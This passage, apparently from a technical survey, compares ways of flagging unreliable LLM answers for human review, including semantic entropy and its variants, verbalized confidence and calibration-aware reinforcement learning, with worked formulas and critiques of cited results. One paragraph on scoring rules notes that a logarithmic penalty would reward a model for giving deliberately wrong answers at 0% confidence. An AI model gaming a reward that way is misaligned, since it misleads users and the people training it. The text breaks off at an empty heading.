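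The last step is the entropy. For each cluster c, one adds the probabilities of the sampled answers in it:

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over the answers s in c

The sampled clusters do not cover everything the model might write, so one divides by their total to get shares that add up to 1:

p_c = P(c | x) / Σ P(c′ | x), summed over all sampled clusters c′

Semantic entropy is then

SE(x) = −Σ p_c ln p_c

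The division also corrects for length normalization, which can push a cluster's total above 1.

The discrete version needs only text. It sets p_c to the fraction of samples in the cluster, n_c / M, where n_c is the number of answers in cluster c and M is the number of samples. Suppose ten samples fall into clusters of 6, 3 and 1. The entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 = 0.898 nats (after rounding)

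where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If all ten samples have the same meaning, the entropy is 0, whether that meaning is right or wrong. If all ten differ, it is ln 10, or 2.303.

The standard version can give a different result for the same clusters. Suppose the ten answers all differ in wording, and their length-normalized probabilities are 0.8 for each answer in the cluster of six, 0.5 for each in the cluster of three and 0.3 for the last answer. The cluster totals are 4.8, 1.5 and 0.3, the shares are 0.727, 0.227 and 0.045, and the entropy falls to 0.709. The tenth answer counts for less because the model gave it a low probability. However, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the two versions give nearly identical cluster shares on average, with an advantage for the standard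 version when a sample contains too many very rare meanings. A deployer without log-probabilities therefore loses little by using the other version.

Entropy also depends on how the minority answers are split, which self-consistency does not measure. Ten answers in clusters of 6, 3 and 1 have an entropy of 0.898, while ten in clusters of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 have an entropy of 1.228, although the majority share is 0.6 in both cases.

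### The 2024 experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 400 test questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (Google searches) and SVAMP (elementary-school word problems). Some datasets come with passages that contain the answers, but the researchers left these out because the models made too few mistakes with them. The six models were LLaMA 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion.

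Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.691 for naive entropy, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a supervised classifier on the model's embeddings. P(True) and the classifier had the advantage of learning from answers already marked right or wrong, which semantic entropy did not use. Semantic entropy's average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, and its discrete version performed about as well.

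The paper also suggests, based on the classifier's lower score, that confabulations make up much of what models get wrong, because a classifier can in principle learn to recognize consistent errors, which semantic entropy misses. But the classifier tested was a logistic regression on the final hidden state, trained on 400 questions per dataset. A stronger classifier might have caught more of the consistent errors, so the result is weak evidence about how common each kind of error is.

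These models are now old, and later results differ. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) repeated the test on four of the datasets with Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 24B. With five samples, discrete semantic entropy had AUROCs from 0.688 to 0.866. It far outperformed P(True) on Llama 2, where P(True) did worse than chance on all four datasets. On Mistral Small the gap was much narrower, with 0.762 against 0.731 on search queries and 0.866 against 0.843 on word problems.

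Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on factual questions with one correct answer each. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.789, self-consistency 0.802, and the perplexity of an answer 0.809. Perplexity did as well as the other two without needing extra samples. The answers were short, which probably helped perplexity, because a name leaves less room for variation in wording than a sentence.

*Efficient Hallucination Detection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest AUROCs for semantic entropy, 0.866 on TriviaQA and 0.930 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with Llama 3.1 8B and five samples. The paper's marking rule probably raises these figures, because it counts a question as a hallucination if any of three sampled answers is wrong. A model that answers a question correctly 70% of the time gets all three right only 34% of the time, so the rule marks most questions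 with varying answers as hallucinations, and semantic entropy measures that variation. On TriviaQA with Llama 2 7B and five samples, the paper reports 0.795, whereas Ciosek and colleagues, who marked a single answer, found about 0.735. On SimpleQA, Llama 2 7B failed 98.5% of the questions under this rule, so its AUROC of 0.930 depends on the few it passed.

### Errors in the clustering

Clustering can separate answers that are all correct. Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the software made two clusters and flagged a confabulation. With an even split, the entropy would be 0.69, as high as if half of the samples had given a different year. Whether the two answers should count as the same depends on whether the reader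 needs the exact day, as a lawyer checking a deadline would.

The opposite mistake, grouping answers that differ in meaning, hides disagreement. The two sotorasib answers discussed earlier, KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D, differ by one letter. If the entailment model treats them as equivalent, all the samples go into one cluster and the entropy is 0.

Li and Du (2026) point out in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* that the order of the samples can also matter. Comparing a new answer with only one member of a cluster is safe if sameness of meaning is transitive, but noisy judgments of it are not. Suppose the entailment model matches answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If B comes first, A and C both join its cluster, and the entropy is 0, indicating full agreement. If A comes first, B joins its cluster but C starts another,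 and the entropy is 0.64.

Ciosek and colleagues found two bugs in the original code. DeBERTa's errors occasionally put identical strings into different clusters, which a check for exact matches prevents. The code also did not store the probabilities of the special tokens that end an answer, so the probabilities of the sampled answers could sum to more than 1.

### Questions with several correct answers

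Even with perfect clustering, a correct answer can score low if the question has more than one right answer. Wang and colleagues contrast their Tylenol question with a request to name an over-the-counter drug for a headache. Again 18 of 20 samples are correct, but 6 give acetaminophen and 12 give ibuprofen, so acetaminophen scores only 0.3.

To measure the effect, they built MACE, a benchmark of 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers each. The questions follow templates such as naming a person who won a given award between two years, and a wider range of years makes more answers correct. For Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy rose with the number of correct answers while both consistency-based scores fell:

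| Correct answers per question | Accuracy | Mean self-consistency | Mean confidence from semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% | 57.9% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% | 49.7% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% | 45.2% |

When the four kinds of question share one review queue, correct answers to open questions take slots that should go to wrong answers to closed questions. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.789 on single-answer questions to 0.725 on the full mixture, and that of self-consistency fell from 0.802 to 0.753. Larger models were affected more. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, mean self-consistency fell by 15.4 percentage points for the 70B model but only 5.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper attributes this to the larger model's wider knowledge, which lets it alternate among more of the correct answers.

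They propose adding up the raw probabilities of the sampled answers, regardless of meaning. In the headache example, acetaminophen and ibuprofen would both have high probabilities, giving a high total, whereas a model that was guessing would produce many answers with low probabilities. If each distinct string counts once, this total is 1 minus the leftover probability that Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues used as an uncertainty score. The method needs log-probabilities but no clustering. Its AUROC was 0.805 on single-answer questions and 0.767 on the full mixture, so it removes only a small part of the problem. It probably works best on short answers like those in MACE, since any particular long sentence has a low probability.

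### Temperature and the number of samples

Semantic entropy depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a model has three possible one-token answers, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the software squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The entropy falls from 0.898 to 0.594. At temperature zero, it is 0 for every question. Farquhar and colleagues did not find their method particularly sensitive to the details of sampling. A change that lowers every entropy may leave the ranking much as it was, but a fixed threshold set at one temperature does not carry over to another.

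The number of samples has a clearer effect on the ranking. With one sample, discrete semantic entropy is always 0. With two, it is either 0 or 0.693, so the review queue consists of two large groups of tied answers. For Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, Ciosek and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.699 with two samples, 0.738 with three and 0.775 with five. Li and Du tested a related score with 3 to 50 samples and found that it performed much worse with three and improved only marginally beyond about ten.

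### Why small samples understate entropy

Ten samples usually miss some of the meanings that the model could have produced. The discrete estimate gives those meanings a probability of zero and divides their share among the ones it has seen, so on average it is too low. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the approximate size of the shortfall as

(r − 1) / (2n) nats

for r possible categories and n samples, when n is large compared with r. With five possible meanings, ten samples understate the entropy by about 0.2 nats and a hundred samples by about 0.02.

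McCabe and colleagues measured the shortfall on five open models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, using semantic entropy from 100 samples as a stand-in for the true value. On BioASQ, the mean squared error of the ten-sample estimate was between 1.64 and 2.04, or a typical error of 1.3 to 1.4 nats. Part of this error arises because the ten-sample estimate cannot exceed 2.303 nats, while the 100-sample estimate can reach 4.605. On HotpotQA, whose questions have one correct answer, the mean squared error was between 0.09 and 0.68.

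Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they happen to catch. A standard remedy uses the singletons, the categories that appear exactly once. If f of n samples are singletons, the estimated probability that the next sample will be something new is f/n. In the 6, 3 and 1 example there is one singleton, so this probability is 0.1. A correction by Chao and Shen (2003) multiplies each share by 0.9, which gives 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09. It then divides each entropy term by the chance that a category of that size would appear in ten samples at all:

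Σ −p ln p / (1 − (1 − p)¹⁰) = 0.333 + 0.369 + 0.355 = 1.057

The corrected entropy is 1.057 instead of 0.898, and most of the increase comes from the smallest cluster. The formula fails if every sample is a singleton, because it leaves no probability for the observed meanings. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine the singleton count with another estimate of the number of meanings, based on how strongly the answers entail one another. Their version reduced the mean squared error on BioASQ to between 0.69 and 0.83.

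A more accurate entropy estimate does not necessarily improve the review queue much, because entropy is underestimated most for questions whose answers have many possible meanings, and these questions usually have high scores already. In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) compared several bias-corrected estimators on six datasets and five models of 3.8 to 32 billion parameters. Most ranked wrong answers better than standard or discrete semantic entropy did, but five of the corrected estimators were within about 0.0006 of one another in AUROC. A method that estimates only the number of meanings, without computing entropy, ranked first. McCabe and Huang acknowledge that finding wrong answers is a ranking task and not a strict test of how accurately a method estimates entropy.

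Clustering errors can instead raise the entropy, when the entailment model splits one meaning into several clusters. If the sample also misses some meanings, the score may be too high or too low.

### Graded similarity

Semantic entropy treats any two clusters as completely different. Five samples of "1998" and five of "1 October 1998" score the same as five of "1998" and five of "2004". *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) replaces the all-or-nothing clusters with degrees of similarity. One writes the similarity of every pair of answers into a table, or kernel, with 1 for identical meanings and 0 for unrelated ones, and divides every entry by the number of answers N. The score is the von Neumann entropy of the resulting matrix K:

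H(K) = −Σ μᵢ ln μᵢ

where the μᵢ are the eigenvalues of K, which add up to 1. If the similarities are all 0 or 1 and form clean clusters, the non-zero eigenvalues are the cluster shares, and the result equals discrete semantic entropy.

The non-zero eigenvalues for two groups of five answers, with similarity s between the groups, are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If the date and the year have a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.325. If two different years have a similarity of 0.2, the eigenvalues are 0.6 and 0.4, and the entropy is 0.673. Semantic entropy is 0.693 in both cases. The graded version fixes the date-and-year problem if the similarities are sensible.

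Choosing the similarities is a new source of error. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) embeds each answer as a vector of length 1 and sets the similarity of two answers to exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between their vectors. It uses γ = 1 on all datasets, whereas the earlier work it takes this kernel from used γ = 100 on one of them. If two vectors have a squared distance of 0.4, their similarity is 0.67 with γ = 1, and answers split equally between the two vectors have an entropy of about 0.45. With γ = 100, the similarity is practically zero and the entropy is back at 0.693. Entropies estimated from finite samples also remain biased, according to the same paper.

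Li and Du address the dependence on sample order. They compute every pairwise similarity from both embeddings and entailment, and then let each answer belong to several clusters in different degrees, so it no longer matters which answer came first. They also replace the von Neumann entropy with the Rényi entropy of order α:

(1 / (1 − α)) ln Σ μᵢ^α

A higher α gives more weight to the dominant meanings. With α = 2 and eigenvalues of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the result is −ln(0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or 0.777, and the smallest eigenvalue hardly affects it. This limits the effect of a single stray sample or a mistaken entailment judgment. On four open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and four datasets, the score had the best or second-best AUROC in most combinations, and α = 2 worked best. Using embeddings with almost no weight on entailment gave the worst results. Embeddings mainly capture topic,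 so two answers on the same subject can have similar vectors and still contradict each other.

*SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the direction of entailment, so the full date can imply the year without the year implying the full date. It also allows clusters within clusters, which kernel entropy does not. In the paper's example, two models spread their answers over equally likely clusters, but one model's clusters form a regular hierarchy of related ideas. Semantic entropy is the same for both models, while the SeSE score is lower for the model with the hierarchy. The paper reports better results than kernel entropy across 29 combinations of model and dataset.

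The extra mathematics of kernel entropy may not be necessary. When McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven scores, three were statistically indistinguishable from first place: kernel entropy and two estimates of the number of meanings. All three use degrees of entailment and ranked above ordinary semantic entropy. Grading the similarities therefore seems to help, but a graded count of meanings may be enough, and it is easier to explain to the people who run the review queue.

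### What it costs

With the standard settings, a deployer generates eleven answers for each one a user sees, ten to estimate the entropy and one to serve. The samples must also be compared for entailment, and each comparison takes two calls to the entailment model, one per direction. If all ten samples match, this requires nine comparisons, or 18 calls. If all ten differ, it requires 45 comparisons and up to 90 calls. Graded methods that fill in the whole similarity table always need all 45 comparisons. These calls usually take little compute compared with generating the answers if the entailment model is small, such as DeBERTa, but a commercial language model used as the judge adds a fee for each call.

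Most of the savings come from drawing fewer samples. Ciosek and colleagues treat the probabilities of the meanings as unknown quantities and average the entropy over all the values that fit the samples, a Bayesian approach. Suppose there are K possible meanings, every set of probabilities is equally plausible beforehand, and n_c of N samples have meaning c. Their formula for the expected entropy then becomes

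h(N + K) − Σ ((n_c + 1) / (N + K)) · h(n_c + 1)

where the sum runs over all K meanings and h(m) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. With two possible meanings, two matching samples give 0.458 nats and ten matching samples give 0.252. Discrete semantic entropy is 0 in both cases, so it treats two matching answers as no weaker evidence than ten.

Their full method also learns from 200 training prompts how many meanings to expect, and it uses the probability of each sampled answer as a lower limit on the probability of its meaning. This limit makes even one sample informative, because if a single answer has a probability of 0.95, the entropy over meanings must be low. For Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, the Bayesian score had an AUROC of 0.731 with one sample, 0.768 with two and 0.792 with five, compared with 0.500, 0.699 and 0.775 for discrete semantic entropy.

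The method also yields a variance, which measures how uncertain the entropy estimate is. An adaptive version keeps sampling until the variance is low enough, so it takes more samples for harder questions. Averaged over the datasets, it needed 59% as many samples as Farquhar and colleagues' method to reach the same AUROC.

Sun and colleagues build on this approach by setting the expected number of meanings separately for each prompt, based on the token probabilities in the first sample. They also search for new meanings by replacing a token that matters to the meaning of an existing answer with one of the three most likely alternatives, then letting the model continue from there. This produces unlikely answers more often than ordinary sampling would, so they give each such answer a lower weight in the estimate.

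On three models of 7 to 24 billion parameters and four datasets, their method needed about half as many samples as existing methods when the sampling budget was small. They report average AUROC gains over the strongest baseline of 12.6% with two samples and 6.3% with five. These appear to be relative gains, since their results table shows average differences in AUROC of about 0.09 and 0.05. The figures also depend on the three-answer marking rule described above, which favours scores based on disagreement. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B and two samples, the full method had an AUROC of 0.855. This fell to 0.823 without the deliberate search, to 0.798 with the Bayesian estimate but a fixed number of samples, and to 0.759 with neither adaptive sampling nor the Bayesian estimate.

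With an average budget of five samples, the adaptive method needed only one or two for many questions in CoQA, a set of conversations about a supplied text. It used nearly the full budget on most SimpleQA questions, so it will probably save fewer samples for a deployer whose users mostly ask hard questions.

Both methods need token probabilities, and the deliberate search also needs the model to continue from an edited answer. Deployers who run an open model can arrange this, but many commercial interfaces do not offer it. Deployers who can see only the output text can still use the simpler Bayesian formula or the correction for unseen meanings. Those with access to internal activations can avoid the extra samples by training a probe to predict semantic entropy.

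## Verbalized confidence

A deployer can also avoid extra samples by asking the model to state its confidence as a probability or certainty label, which is called verbalized confidence. This method needs only text output, which every interface provides, so it works even when a provider hides log-probabilities and fixes the temperature. Stating a number at the end of an answer adds only a few tokens, while semantic entropy with the standard settings requires generating ten more answers.

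### Ways of asking

| Format | Example prompt | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "Answer the question. Then give the chance that your answer is correct, from 0 to 100." | An answer and, say, 85 |
| Label | "Answer the question. Then choose one: certain, fairly confident, somewhat unsure, mostly guessing, no idea." | An answer and a label |
| Answer or pass | "A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2, and a pass earns 0. Answer or write PASS." | An answer or PASS |

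Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) used these labels and this scoring in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. A label gives at most five levels, and the deployer has to convert it into a probability before applying a cost rule. The third format builds the threshold into the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 2, and a pass scores 0. If the chance of being right is q, the expected score for answering is q − 2(1 − q), which is positive only when q is above 2/3. With a penalty of k points the cutoff is k/(k + 1), so under a penalty of 9 the model should answer only when q is above 90%. But a pass leaves the reviewer without a draft, and the deployer can't match the number of passes to a review budget without asking the question again with a different penalty.

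The deployer can ask for confidence in the same reply as the answer or in a follow-up request that quotes the answer. A follow-up takes more computation because the model has to process the question and answer again, but it avoids the risk that a badly worded combined prompt will change the answer. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave seven small models trivia questions with an instruction to classify their confidence in "the answer above", although they had not answered yet. Accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven. Extracting the number can also go wrong. According to *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, one reasoning model wrote the marker for its final answer while still reasoning, so the software had to ignore all but the last marker.

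### Five Qwen2.5 models under three formats

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the three formats measure the same thing. They preregistered their hypotheses and ran five open Qwen2.5 models: instruction-tuned versions with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter base model. Each model answered 500 questions in each of six task tiers, for 15,000 answers in all. Three tiers tested factual recall, using PopQA questions about very popular subjects, PopQA questions about obscure ones, and SimpleQA. The other three tested reasoning, using GSM8K (school word problems), easy MATH problems, and hard MATH problems. Human graders agreed with 195 of the 200 automatic grades they checked.

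If the formats measured one underlying confidence, they would rank the same questions in a similar order. The study's threshold for each pair was a rank correlation of at least 0.60, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.126 between numbers and labels, −0.069 between numbers and the pass decision, and 0.247 between labels and the pass decision. For the same questions, a review queue based on numbers could therefore contain quite different answers from one based on labels.

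The numbers hardly varied, with 13,121 of the 15,000 numeric replies at 90 or above. Yet in 26.8% of those cases, the model declined to answer the same question under the scoring rule, even though an answer with a 90% chance of being right would earn 0.7 points on average. The base model used almost no labels except "certain" and "no idea", so the authors excluded its confidence reports and could not test how instruction tuning affects stated confidence.

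The comparison of stated confidence with other signals used the 842 test questions that had all three measures: labels converted to probabilities, a probe, and agreement among ten samples.

| Signal | Calibration error (ECE) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated label | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

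The stated label has the lowest calibration error of the three scores and sample agreement the highest, but the order is reversed for resolution. The models answered 28% of these questions correctly, so a perfect score would have a resolution of 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.20. Stated confidence reaches about 16% of that and sample agreement about 31%.

The low calibration error results largely from how the labels were processed. They appear to have been recalibrated separately for each combination of model and task, using answers already marked right or wrong. In nine of the ten combinations, the recalibrated confidence never rose above 50%. Scores that stay near the average accuracy have a low calibration error even when they poorly distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

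Even a resolution of 0.032 may be an overestimate. The 842 questions mix easy and hard tasks, and recalibrating each task separately gives it its own typical confidence. Part of the resolution therefore comes from knowing which task a question belongs to, which doesn't help a deployer whose questions are all of one kind. This applies to all three signals. Recalibration raised the rank correlation between stated confidence and the probe from 0.086 to 0.83, which the authors attribute mostly to differences in difficulty.

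With a 50% cutoff, 86 of the 842 answers had low stated confidence but high agreement between samples, and 9 had high stated confidence but low agreement. This imbalance arises mostly because the recalibrated confidence labels rarely exceed 50%. Probes could predict disagreement between samples at earlier layers for recall questions than for reasoning questions, but for recall, the words of the question usually predicted it about as well.

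### Piled-up scores and the review threshold

Cacioli tested seven instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on 524 TriviaQA questions and found even more clustering with a numeric prompt. On average, 91.7% of confidence ratings were 95 or above, and two models never gave a rating below 50. AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 300 wrong, and gives 917 answers the same top score. Reviewers can read 200 answers, so they start with the 83 that scored lower. If half of those are wrong, they find about 42 errors, then pick 117 answers at random from the top group and find about 33 more. Error recall is 25%, compared with 20% for random selection and 67% for a perfect ranking. Recalibration can't help, because it gives all 917 answers the same new score, so the deployer needs a second signal to rank them.

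Models tend to repeat a few confidence values, which leaves few useful thresholds for triggering review. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on multiple-choice questions and word problems, and each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. With that model, a deployer who escalates everything below 100 reviews 31.6% of answers and releases the rest with an error rate of 21%, and the only stricter threshold sends every answer to review.

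Dai and Wang report an AUROC of 0.79 for the same model, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The model's overall accuracy was 78%, only slightly lower than its accuracy when it stated a confidence of 100. If those rates held on each dataset, the AUROC could not exceed about 0.57. The clustering of confidence scores is simple to count and probably more reliable than the AUROC.

The researchers also tried other scales. Asking for a number from 0 to 20 made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. An accuracy-adjusted measure of this separation rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini. When the scale started at 60, the replies still stayed near the top. A shorter scale is easy to try, but these gains are small.

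### Frontier models

Some larger models from 2026 use more of the scale, which makes a threshold useful. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more and got 21 wrong, so a threshold of 90 would have caught none of the errors. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave 26 answers a confidence below 90, including 8 of its 13 errors. Reviewing those 26 answers (21%) would have left an error rate of 5.2% among the rest, compared with 10.6% for all its answers. These counts are small, and the automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their formatting.

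The best models are also better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and a prompt explaining the confidence scale (50 for a coin flip, 25 for a random guess among four options). Claude Opus 4.6 had a calibration error of 0.069, close to a human volunteer's 0.053, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 0.344. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. Some models from a month earlier overstated their accuracy by more than 20 points.

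Both of those tests offered a fixed set of answers. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) used an open-ended task in which models had to name the author of a text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 16.9% of the time and stated an average confidence of 14.9%. It stated at least 25% confidence for 18.1% of its answers, and 76.2% of those were right, compared with about 4% of the rest. GPT-6.1 Sol and the Gemini 4 models were overconfident, but their stated confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones well. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated an average confidence of 43% and was right 5% of the time.

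On ordinary factual questions the advantage over small models is less clear. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a number before they answered and again in a follow-up request that quoted the answer:

| Model and task | AUROC before answering | AUROC after answering | Calibration error after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, TriviaQA | 0.567 | 0.606 | 0.194 |
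| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.4, logic puzzles | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, TriviaQA | 0.656 | 0.703 | 0.077 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.500 | 0.791 | 0.108 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic puzzles | 0.767 | 0.695 | 0.472 |

GPT-5.4's score of 0.606 on TriviaQA falls within the range Cacioli measured on the same dataset for models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and Claude's 0.703 is only slightly above it. A larger model also makes fewer trivia errors, and the remaining ones may be harder to spot. Asking for confidence after the answer usually works better, especially for Claude on mathematics, but on logic puzzles it made Claude's confidence estimates worse by both measures.

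In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found terrible calibration but a useful ranking, the reverse of the Qwen2.5 result. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, which implies that it would settle about 54, but it settled 9. The AUROC was still 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures that it rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70, so a mathematician with time for only 17 problems would have done well to start with those. The AUROC is imprecise because there were only nine successes.

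Stated confidence can also be useless on some subjects even when it is informative on average. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) covers 33 models on multiple-choice exam questions. One model had an AUROC of 0.712 overall, 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485 on natural science, which is no better than chance. Kale found that stated confidence stayed fairly reliable when questions were translated into Marathi but became less reliable on questions about local Marathi news. A deployer therefore has to test stated confidence on the subjects users ask about.

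### Rewards for honest probabilities

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident guess costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, make the model state a probability q as well and subtract its squared error:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. They call the method RLCR. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward works out to p² − (q − p)². The model does best by stating q = p, and by choosing the answer with the highest p.

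Not every scoring rule has both properties. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% earns an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0, so the model would learn to give wrong answers. Squared error avoids this because it cannot exceed 1. It penalizes mild overconfidence only lightly, since claiming 100% when the true chance is 80% lowers the expected reward from 0.64 to 0.60.

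Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the needed paragraphs to create uncertainty. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and hardly changed accuracy (63.0% to 62.1%). On six other datasets, it cut the error from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large.

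On HotpotQA, its training task, RLCR helped less with selecting answers for review than its calibration figures suggest. It raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, but the average token probability of the ordinary model's answer already had an AUROC of 0.72, despite a calibration error of 0.36. RLCR outperformed token probability on the other datasets, 0.68 to 0.60. On mathematics it reached 0.67, while a separate model trained to spot errors reached 0.78. Adding some supervised training before RLCR also raised its AUROC to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects was then 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

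Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that using a single reward for accuracy and calibration makes the two goals interfere. If an overconfident model's confidence rises with its accuracy, training it to answer more questions correctly also raises its confidence and worsens its calibration. They therefore reward the reasoning tokens for correctness and the confidence tokens for calibration. The calibration target also includes the model's success rate over a group of attempts at the same question, which is less noisy than the result of a single attempt. On mathematics problems, their method cut Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128 and beat RLCR's accuracy by 4.3%. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the squared-error reward but also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning.

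Reinforcement learning can also train a version of the pass decision. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, the model chooses whether to solve a problem or delegate it before answering, and earns a reward when the choice matches its earlier record on that problem. For Qwen3-4B on mathematics, this raised macro F1, a score that gives both choices equal weight, from 0.51 to 0.80, compared with 0.78 for self-consistency with five samples. Supervised training on the choices alone reduced the mathematics performance of six models to a third of its original level on average. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if any of five attempts succeeded, so the model can correctly choose to solve a problem and still give the user a wrong answer.

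### Turning sample agreement into words

Distillation trains a model to give, in one reply, a confidence estimate that would otherwise require many samples. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, sampled several answers to each training question and recorded the share that agreed with the most common one. They converted that share into the accuracy they had observed at that level of agreement, then trained the model to give the most common answer with that accuracy as its confidence. For GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K, the AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and the calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04. Accuracy across the three training subjects did not change significantly. The gains were smaller in medicine and law, which the training had not covered. Training a model to give numeric confidence did not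 reliably make it better at picking which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly.

A similar attempt on a smaller model failed because of how the author chose the training data. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, drew ten answers from Gemma 3 4B to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set a target confidence from the number of correct ones, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Following a pre-registered plan, Cacioli kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching the model false answers. This removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets, and most of the remaining 1,107 had a target of 95%. A model can fit such data by always writing 95%, and the trained model nearly always did so. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%.

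Cacioli then ran an unplanned experiment, training on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order stayed at 0.501. The new model stated 5% confidence for 494 test answers and 95% for 498, and almost never a value in between. It was right on 22.3% of the low-confidence answers and 77.1% of the high-confidence ones. Reviewing every low-confidence answer would catch 77% of the errors. If reviewers could read only 20% of all test answers, they could cover two fifths of the low-confidence group, chosen at random, and would catch about 31% of the errors, compared with 40% for a perfect ranking. Accuracy was still 7.5 points lower than before training.

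The study reports an AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency" over ten samples and describes the trained model as keeping most of that signal in a single reply. But the ten-sample score counts how many samples match the reference answer, so it can't be computed without knowing the right answer. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, true self-consistency is 1 and this score is 0. All ten samples were wrong on 729 of the 2,000 training questions, and a real agreement score would have ranked any of these answers among the safest if the samples all repeated the same mistake. The 0.999 shows that the model tends to succeed or fail on the same questions each time, but it doesn't measure how well sample agreement would find errors in use.

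## P(True) self-evaluation

P(True) asks the model whether its answer is true or false and measures confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to those two words. This avoids a problem with asking for confidence as a number, where models tend to repeat a few high values. The method requires access to token probabilities, but it doesn't require training or generating several answers to the same question.

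### Procedure and formula

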